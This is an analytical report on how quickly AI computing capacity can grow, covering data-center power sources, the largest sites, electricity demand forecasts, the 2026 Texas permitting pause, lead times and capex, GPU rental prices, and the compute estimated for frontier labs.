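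Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. The leading supplier, Bloom Energy, promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power an entire data center within 90 days, and planned to double its factory capacity to two gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. The utility American Electric Power agreed in January 2026 to buy $2.65 billion of Bloom's cells under an option for up to 900 megawatts, which implies a price of at least $2.9 billion per gigawatt. That is more than turbines cost, but buyers can get the cells years sooner.

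Batteries can cover the hours when the grid is short of power, and some data centers install them to get a grid connection sooner, according to Latitude Media's *The great electron race*. They can't replace a power plant, because they run down after a few hours. At $250 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that supplies one gigawatt for four hours costs about $1 billion.

Restarting closed nuclear plants adds steady power, but the United States has only three suitable reactors: Three Mile Island Unit 1 (835 megawatts), Palisades (800) and Duane Arnold (600). CSIS says the owners of the others have dismantled them too far. Microsoft will buy the output of Three Mile Island, due back in 2028 according to CSIS, and Google has agreed to buy power from Duane Arnold, due in 2029. A data center can also connect directly to a running power plant, though this adds no generation. AP News (2025) reported that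 federal regulators moved in December 2025 to make such connections easier.

The option with the most potential is for data centers to use less electricity when demand peaks. Grid operators build for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. According to an estimate Ostrovsky cites, the American grid could accommodate 76 gigawatts of data centers without new power plants if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, all at peak times. That cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. For a site that costs $8.5 billion a year, the lost computing time would be worth about $21 million. Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. An operator has to pause training runs safely or move customers' work elsewhere at short notice, and the utility has to trust the operator to do so.

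| Option | How soon | Cost per gigawatt | Scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Months if rented, around 2030 if newly ordered | About $2 billion | Gigawatts per site | About four years of orders at GE Vernova |
| Fuel cells | About three months for a first site | At least $2.9 billion | About 2 gigawatts a year from Bloom | Factory capacity |
| Batteries | Months | About $1 billion for four hours | Hundreds of megawatts per site | Need recharging |
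| Restarted nuclear plants | 2028-2029 for the data-center deals | About $1.9 billion (Three Mile Island) | 2.2 gigawatts in total | Only three plants |
| Cutting demand at peaks | When the utility agrees | About $21 million a year | Up to 76 gigawatts nationally | Technical difficulty and grid rules |

The turbine cost comes from Bernstein's budget for a Blackwell site, and the nuclear cost from the $1.6 billion that Three Mile Island's owner expected to spend. Many developers will combine several of these power sources. Meta's Louisiana site, for example, will have two gas plants nearby, and Meta is also buying 1.5 gigawatts of solar power for it.

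### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computing equipment, excluding power for cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts. The Abilene campus was third with 824 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be larger than all three when it reaches its planned 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

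Companies rarely publish these figures, so Epoch estimates them. It looks for new sites in news reports and planning documents, then buys detailed satellite images and counts the cooling units and their fans. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch calculates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then corrects for heat from other equipment to estimate the computing power in megawatts.

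At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The method can fail if Epoch misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Fairwater in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

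Air permits can be used to check estimates of a site's power demand. They list the capacity of the backup generators, which is often close to the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI multiplies that number by the power each chip needs, which is more reliable than counting cooling fans. For Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

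About 80% of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is only 10%, so their order could easily be wrong. Including power for cooling and losses may also reverse the order. Epoch's default allowance for these is 20% at Amazon's sites and 40% at SpaceX's, which would put Colossus 2 ahead in total site power, at 1.32 gigawatts against 1.24 for New Carlisle.

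Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is growth of 2.3 times and 3.3 times a year. Computing capacity has grown faster because chips do about 40% more work per watt each year (2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2). Both records used to grow more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that between 2019 and 2025 the power of the leading systems doubled every year and their performance every nine months.

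The seven-month figure comes from only ten observations, several of them from the same sites as they expanded. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates to allow for errors in the data, most growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch has also lowered some forecasts. In 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, but its later estimate for July was 1.1 million.

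According to Epoch, no site is likely to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The capacity of the largest site should then return to its trend, with about 3.5 million H100 equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana in early 2028.

### How much electricity AI will need

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run, including cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. Data centers typically draw 60-80% of their capacity on average. At 70%, those chips would use about 184 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

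The IEA estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. NYU DRI puts demand above 1,000 TWh in 2026, which looks too high and may come from an older IEA scenario that included cryptocurrency mining. The IEA's 2030 projection could be too low, because AI alone will pass 945 TWh a year during 2028 if its power capacity keeps doubling every year.

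Forecasts for the United States differ widely too. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports an estimate by Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, that American AI capacity could grow from about five gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. The five-gigawatt figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's later worldwide estimate of 30 gigawatts, since a large share of that is in the United States. CSIS estimates that all American data centers under development that could open by 2030 total more than 80 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky says AI's demand alone could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continues.

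Estimates of delay also vary. The IEA warned in 2025 that grid problems put about 20% of planned data-center projects at risk of delay. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. The NYU DRI figure covers a single year and includes cancellations, so the problem hasn't necessarily more than doubled.

### Whether power is the binding limit

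CSIS calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on American computing capacity. In ideal conditions, American power plants can produce 1,318 gigawatts, 172 gigawatts more than in 2010. But coal plants have closed, and much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which grid operators can count on less when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, counts on only 13% of a solar farm's capacity at peak times and 34% of an onshore wind farm's, compared with 84% for coal. Applying such percentages to the whole country, CSIS finds that dependable capacity has been flat since 2010 and may have fallen. Each new gigawatt of data centers therefore needs another gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region.

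Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably build enough generating capacity. Utilities added little for decades because demand barely grew, so their record is weak evidence of how much they could add now. Electricity is also cheap compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

CSIS and Ostrovsky disagree less about the grid than it first appears. CSIS counts capacity at the hours of highest demand, when almost none is spare. The 76 gigawatts that Ostrovsky mentions is available only to data centers that cut back during those hours. CSIS's one-for-one rule applies to data centers that can't.

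The claim that electricity is cheap can be tested with a one-gigawatt site, including cooling. Of the roughly $30 billion that such a site costs, Epoch AI's breakdown implies that $20.5 billion is for computing equipment and $9.5 billion for construction. With the same assumptions as in the earlier revenue test (six years for equipment, 20 years for construction, 6% financing), the yearly cost before electricity is:

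$20.5 billion ÷ 6 + $9.5 billion ÷ 20 + 6% of $30 billion = about $5.7 billion

At 70% of capacity, the site uses 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Large American industrial customers pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average American household price, adjusted for inflation, has been between about 15 and 20 cents since 2000, so using it is a demanding test.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year ($ billion) | Share of total yearly cost |
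|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | 0.49 | 8% |
| 15 cents | 0.92 | 14% |
| 20 cents | 1.23 | 18% |

With Bernstein's $47 billion estimate for a Vera Rubin site, electricity's share of costs at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour falls to about 5%. Including staff and repairs, which the calculation leaves out, would lower it further.

Ostrovsky is right that companies can afford expensive power. Paying 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 would add about $0.7 billion a year, while leaving the finished site idle for a year would waste $5.7 billion. That explains why xAI rented generators. But higher bids don't shorten GE Vernova's backlog. As with memory chips, they mostly determine who gets the equipment until manufacturers expand their factories.

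The United States added more than 220 gigawatts of gas generation between 2001 and 2005, compared with the 30-70 gigawatts that CSIS expects by 2030. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, argues that it is technically feasible for the country to build the necessary plants and pipelines, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. This view may underrate the shortage of turbines and transformers, but it is consistent with the long waits for grid studies and permits.

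For now, power seems to limit where and when particular sites open more than it limits the industry's total computing capacity. Nvidia's customers wanted more chips in late 2026 than it could supply, which would be surprising if most of them had nowhere to run the chips. Some surely ordered before they did, as Microsoft had done in 2025. A promise of power isn't enough to attract a customer. Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered campus in Texas, lost 34% of its market value in a day in December 2025, after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million agreement to help fund construction.

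Power could become a tighter limit than chips around 2028. Several new memory and processor fabs should be producing by then, but turbines ordered in 2026 may not arrive until about 2030. How serious that gap becomes will depend largely on whether data centers cut their power use at peak times.

### Local opposition and the Texas pause

The companies that build data centers get most of the benefit, while people living nearby can face noise, pollution and competition for water. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near xAI's first Colossus site after the company installed gas turbines, according to University of Tennessee researchers. Data centers also create few permanent jobs relative to the money invested. Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. The city still expects about $30 million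 a year in revenue after a tax reduction.

The effect on electricity bills is less clear. States with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, because a utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But in PJM's region, wholesale prices rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts of future demand instead.

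Opposition has already stopped projects in many places. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Texas had been one of the easiest places to build, but on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and to approve no more until they finished. Developers had to disclose their owners, financing, water and power use, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

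ERCOT postponed Batch Zero days before it was due to classify the requests. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That demand exceeds the power needed to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so presumably much of it came from projects that were years from opening anyway.

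Sites with their own generation and no grid connection could probably avoid the August order. But on September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). Off-grid gas plants need those permits. The agency initially kept approving some of the plants, then suspended those approvals after campaigners noticed.

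Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium of her own. Two weeks later the environmental agency resumed normal reviews, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the agency's first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase. ERCOT had answers from 93% of the 465 projects in its review but had not yet published its findings. It planned to report on December 10 and discuss the results with regulators a week later, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

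Construction continued during the pause at sites that already had power. Epoch estimates that Abilene's last two buildings came online around November 1, though Oracle hasn't confirmed it. Projects still waiting for a connection face more uncertainty. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has said she will keep approvals on hold until lawmakers pass stricter rules. The Texas legislature's regular session runs until the end of May, so a new pause could last well into 2027.

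## How long money takes to become working capacity

A company that orders servers for a finished building can be running them within a year. If it pays for a new chip fab instead, the chips may not reach a data center until after 2030. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow with the amount a single AI lab invests in computing.

| What the lab needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
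| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1-2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10-30 billion | 2-3 years |
| A major expansion of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4-5 years |

The dollar amounts are the lab's total investment in computing. A lab that invests $300 billion doesn't spend it all on a fab, but it needs more chips than existing fabs can supply.

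Some of these estimates rest on only a few cases. The six-month estimate for buying GPUs is based partly on Meta's wait for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For a fab expansion, Epoch AI allows 12-18 months for ASML's machines to arrive, plus time to install them and get most of the dies to work. The estimate for a new fab adds time for permits and other preparation to the roughly three years TSMC needs to build one in Arizona. TSMC builds most of its fabs in Taiwan, where the wait may be shorter.

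The data-center estimates have been fairly accurate. The developer Crusoe planned to bring the Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, and seems to have roughly kept to that schedule. In 2025, Meta's Hyperion looked likely to open in late 2029 or 2030, but later forecasts have it running on a very large scale by early 2028. The estimate for renting has been less accurate, because anyone who wants thousands of GPUs in 2026 has to compete for them.

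### Why longer waits could slow investment

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though later in the same essay it uses eight months and says four is plausible. Epoch expects the longer lead times to slow investment because the returns are uncertain. GATE, an economic model, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result Epoch calls dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

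Funders are more likely to increase their investment in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and to check the returns before the next step. A lab that buys GPUs can start earning revenue from them within a year, but if it needs a new power plant, its funders may wait three years to see any returns, and a new fab takes longer still. The time between funding decisions therefore grows as the steps get larger.

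Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If that grew by a factor of 2.2 every year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected reaching $1 trillion to take until about 2035.

That five-year delay is much longer than one year per tenfold increase would imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, which should add less than two years. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate. That makes sense if each step has to wait for the results of the previous one, but it is far too pessimistic if companies place their next orders before the last ones have arrived.

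If a company doubles its orders every year and each order takes three years to arrive, its deliveries also double every year, three years later. A long lead time therefore delays growth, but growth slows only while the lead time is getting longer. Orders that grow 2.2 times a year take 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If the lead time lengthens by a year over that period, deliveries take 3.9 years to grow tenfold, or 1.8 times a year. That slowdown would put the $1 trillion lab in about 2032, not 2035.

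The largest companies place overlapping orders, as Alphabet's purchase commitments and Meta's leases on unfinished data centers show. They also don't have to commit all the money for a site at the start. On Microsoft's July 2026 call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company can "late bind" its more expensive components, meaning it can decide on them shortly before it needs them. Land, construction, power and cooling make up about a third of a Vera Rubin site's cost. A company can therefore start a building two years ahead and see how demand develops before deciding whether to spend the other two-thirds on chips.

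This works only if chips are available at short notice, and in 2026 they often weren't. Someone has to order memory years ahead. Nvidia's supply commitments cover much of this advance ordering, so its customers can decide later than they otherwise could.

### Testing the claim against OpenAI's growth

OpenAI's capacity, measured in gigawatts, later turned out to have tripled in 2025. The 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI assumed refers instead to OpenAI's annual spending on computing, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Spending also lags behind year-end capacity, because a data center that opens in December adds little to that year's bill.

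The comparison is fairer if the figures are in the same unit. If chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year, multiplying spending by 2.2 in a year should multiply computing power by about 2.9. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Spending can also be compared directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

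| Measure of OpenAI's growth | Growth per year in Epoch AI's 2025 projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 2.2 times | About 3 times (planned for 2026) |
| Computing power | 2.9 times (converted) | About 4 times (2025) |

On both measures, growth was faster than the projection assumed even before any slowdown. But part of the 2026 increase probably reflects higher prices. GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, and if OpenAI paid that increase on everything it rented, triple the spending would buy only 2.3 times as much time on the same chips.

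OpenAI is also a weak test of the theory because it rents most of its computing power from a much larger industry, so it can grow quickly by taking capacity that would have gone to other customers. Spending by the companies that build the data centers is better evidence. Capex growth at the four largest buyers was 67% in 2025 and is expected to be 76-81% in 2026, so longer lead times haven't slowed it yet. They could still slow it around 2028-2030, when the industry will depend more on fabs and power plants that nobody has started building.

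### The 122-day data center

xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI says a project of that size typically takes two years. The build shows that a determined company can shorten construction enormously, but it doesn't show that the whole industry can.

xAI relied on rented generators, and there are only so many of those to rent. The 122 days are also less than the half-year that buying the chips usually takes, so xAI had probably arranged for them before work began. The site was also small by 2026 standards, and the much larger Colossus 2 has grown more slowly than first forecast.

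Developers can also save time by applying for permits before they have funding. Applying costs relatively little, but if many developers apply for sites they may never build, the queues get longer for everyone.

### Where a 2026 dollar goes

The table follows money that a company commits on July 1, 2026, using the lead times above.

| Use of the money | First milestone | Working AI capacity |
|---|---|---|
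| Servers for a finished building | Delivery around January 2027 | January-April 2027 |
| A new one-gigawatt campus | First buildings between mid-2027 and mid-2028 | Full capacity between mid-2028 and mid-2029 |
| A new leading-edge fab | First large output between mid-2030 and mid-2031 | Between late 2030 and early 2032 |

The server dates apply only to buyers who already have a place in the queue. Servers must also be installed and tested after they arrive. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, but by late that year it took weeks, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half in its largest regions in the year to June 2026. Each cut in this time brings capacity forward only once. Going from three months to one lets a company use two months' worth of deliveries early, or about a sixth of a year's additions.

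A company spends most of a campus's budget late, because it buys the servers as the buildings open. Much of the spending from a 2026 decision would therefore appear in 2028 capex. The dates also depend on whether the site can get power. A developer that needs a grid connection in Northern Virginia, or has to order a gas turbine, could wait until 2030 or later.

For the fab, the last column adds about two months for packaging and testing, and another three to six to put the chips into operation. A new fab approved now will therefore add almost no working AI capacity by 2030. Expanding an existing fab is faster and could add working capacity around the end of 2028. The fabs due to open in 2027 and 2028 result from earlier decisions.

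Companies usually record capex after they commit to the spending. Microsoft, for example, counts equipment as capex on receipt, so the servers in its 2026 capex are already on site or will be by December. Analysts can therefore estimate how much of the equipment bought with the year's capex can be working by a given date.

The four largest buyers should spend about $730 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald's totals imply about $133 billion in the first quarter, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third, which leaves $215 billion for the fourth. The estimate below assumes 65% of this spending goes to servers and networking, as at Alphabet, and 35% to sites. In the short-delay case, equipment starts working after one quarter and a site takes two years to build. In the long-delay case, these take two quarters and three years respectively.

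Sites take years to build, so 2026 spending on them covers some buildings that are nearly finished and others that have barely begun. If companies spread the cost of a two-year project evenly, a quarter of the year's site spending goes to buildings that open in 2026, half to those opening in 2027, and a quarter to those opening in 2028. For a three-year project, the shares are a sixth in 2026, a third in 2027 and half in later years.

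| When 2026 capex starts working | Short delays ($ billion) | Long delays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 400 | 240 |
| 2027 | 270 | 360 |
| 2028 or later | 60 | 130 |

Between a third and just over half of 2026 capex can become working capacity by the end of that year, and more than 80% by the end of 2027. This estimate is generous in assuming that a powered building is ready for every server. It also treats all capex as AI spending, although some of it pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

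Most of the record spending in the fourth quarter will not add capacity until 2027. If the four companies stopped buying equipment on New Year's Day, their computing power would keep growing for several months as they installed what they already had.

### When extra money mostly raises prices

Over a year or so, buyers can't get factories to produce much more than they already planned. If total spending grows faster than output, the price has to rise:

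growth in price = growth in spending ÷ growth in output

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion on chips one year and $150 billion the next, but factories can make only 20% more chips. The average price then rises by 25% (1.50 ÷ 1.20 = 1.25). Of the extra $50 billion, $20 billion would have covered the additional chips at the old price, and the other $30 billion pays for higher prices.

A single buyer may not notice this, because if it raises its budget by 50% and the others don't, it can outbid them and get nearly 50% more chips. When all buyers raise their budgets together, they mostly bid up prices. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but the extra chips arrive only as fast as the fab schedules above allow.

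The memory market in 2026 closely resembles this example. In the third quarter, SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM and its prices rose more than 25%, so its customers paid about 38% more (1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375). Only about a quarter of that increase bought more memory.

These prices raise capex without adding capacity. Microsoft said that higher component prices contributed to its $41 billion of capex in April-June 2026. About two-thirds of that total went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of that equipment and memory prices rose by half, the same equipment would cost 10% more and total capex would rise by almost 7%. Hood said Microsoft can reflect higher costs in its newer cloud contracts, so its customers will pay part of the increase.

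Rental prices are a clearer sign of scarcity, because a customer who pays more to rent an H100 than a year ago gets the same computing power. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports rental price increases in 2026, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compiled from Ornn Data figures.

| GPU | Increase in rental price since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 160% |
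| B200 (Blackwell) | 120% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell, for workstations) | About 65% |
| H100 (Hopper) | 35% |

Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and benefits when demand looks strong, but other sources also show rising prices. The size of the increase is less certain because measures differ. In mid-October, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices for different chips also don't move together. In the last week of November, the B200's price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Large customers often have multiyear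 contracts, so the average price they pay has probably risen much less than these figures suggest.

Some customers pay extra to get chips sooner. In China, a batch of 128 H200 servers available in about 20 days rented for 127,000 yuan per server per month in October. That was 14% more than the price quoted in September for the same servers on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*. Part of the difference may be a discount for committing for five years.

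### Microsoft's missing capacity

Microsoft has had trouble turning money into capacity for more than a year. In mid-2025 Hood expected its capacity shortage to ease during the fiscal year ending in June 2026, but by October she no longer expected this, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). The company had just spent $34.9 billion in a quarter, almost $5 billion more than it had forecast. A year later, demand still exceeded its capacity, and its spending was below forecast.

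In July 2026 Microsoft told investors to expect more than $50 billion of capex in the July-September quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion. Its investor-relations chief, Jonathan Neilson, attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of cloud capacity from outside suppliers, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026). Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that Hood referred more specifically to "GPU-as-a-Service contracts", under which another company installs and runs the GPUs and Microsoft rents them.

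Late deliveries lower Microsoft's capex because a finance lease counts toward capex only once it starts, which can't happen until the GPUs are ready. Microsoft could afford the extra spending, since its free cash flow was still positive.

The delay was small compared with Microsoft's expansion. At Bernstein's $47 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion pays for about a tenth of a gigawatt, and Microsoft had added a full gigawatt in the previous quarter. Azure's revenue still grew by 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft had partly made up for its shortage by using its existing equipment more efficiently. By July, it was getting four times as much work from the computing power behind its Copilot assistant as at the start of the year.

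Renting from neoclouds lets Microsoft add capacity without waiting for its own buildings, but the neoclouds need the same chips, transformers and electricians. Mint mentions electricity shortages and local opposition as possible reasons for the delays but doesn't tie either to a particular supplier. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that one neocloud, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, and that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. Hood expects some of the late capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

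## How much AI computing exists, and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, with 12-16 million running. Nvidia's GPUs make up more than 13 million of the 20 million. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the method. Because Epoch AI could not count chips directly, it estimates sales of each chip model from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and news reports, then converts the numbers into H100e.

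The conversion uses each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, because inference often depends more on how quickly memory supplies data.

Epoch's ownership data end in 2025. The growth formula in the first section projects about 49 million H100e sold by the end of 2026. The best physical evidence is Epoch's survey of individual data centers, which by September 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

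Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because a company such as Nvidia may record a sale when it ships a GPU to a server maker, before the server is built, delivered and installed. Epoch allows between half a quarter and two quarters for these steps. When the stock of chips triples in a year, it grows by about 32% each quarter, so a one-quarter delay means that only 76% of the chips sold are running (1 ÷ 1.32), and a two-quarter delay means that only 58% are. That gives about 15 million or 12 million H100e, close to Epoch's figures. Chips waiting for a building with power, like Microsoft's in 2025, would lower the number further.

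### Owners and users

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Alphabet alone owned about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs. A hyperscaler may rent its chips to a frontier lab or a bank, or use them itself to choose advertisements, so it is hard to tell from ownership who uses the chips.

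Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier labs used at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25-2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01-2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84-1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61-1.64 million |
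| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55-0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running if installation took one quarter. If it took two quarters, their share would have been about 47%, even though Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. The five labs' share is therefore probably under half, though only slightly if installation is slow.

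The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips. For DeepMind, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with the roughly 3.4 million H100e that Google had running. Google has said that about half of its capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to answer requests from business customers, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million H100e. Meta's split is just as uncertain, because its advertising and recommendation systems are also large AI models.

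### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its power capacity over several years.

| End of year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Epoch AI's conversion (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 0.10 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 0.39 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million |

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled each year, and its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold. A gigawatt of computing equipment can run about 690,000 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI's 2025 mix provided the equivalent of about 0.9 million H100s per gigawatt. As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s, 6% below its power-based estimate.

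The estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 is less reliable because it comes from an OpenAI memo to investors that argued OpenAI was ahead. It also looks high given that Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's. The gap in spending may be partly because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year. Epoch estimates that one Indiana campus gave Anthropic 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

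Neither company has published a comparable figure for late 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each would have 5-6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Anthropic's known additions raise its original 1.4 gigawatts to only a little over 2. The Indiana campus has grown by about 0.4 gigawatts since late 2025, and Anthropic has rented SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. The rest of the forecast capacity would have to come from Google's TPUs, Amazon's other sites and smaller suppliers. Anthropic's spending on computing does suggest rapid growth. It reached almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, though some of the increase came from higher prices.

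OpenAI has announced much larger figures. It reached its target of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, but that total includes contracted capacity, and three gigawatts were contracted in the 90 days before the announcement. Much of the total can't have been running, since OpenAI itself forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. In August it leased another campus of 10 gigawatts (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It is also still signing much smaller deals, such as one for 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

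In an April memo, OpenAI set a goal of 30 gigawatts by 2030 and said it expected Anthropic to have 7-8 gigawatts at the end of 2027 (Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). Anthropic has since signed many more contracts. By June 30 it had about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, but had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in six months (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its reliance on leases may lessen, because it also plans to set up its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

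### How long labs can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's computing stock by taking a larger share of it. To illustrate how far this can go, Epoch AI supposes that the two labs have 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33). The table also shows a case in which the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate the earlier formula gives for 2026.

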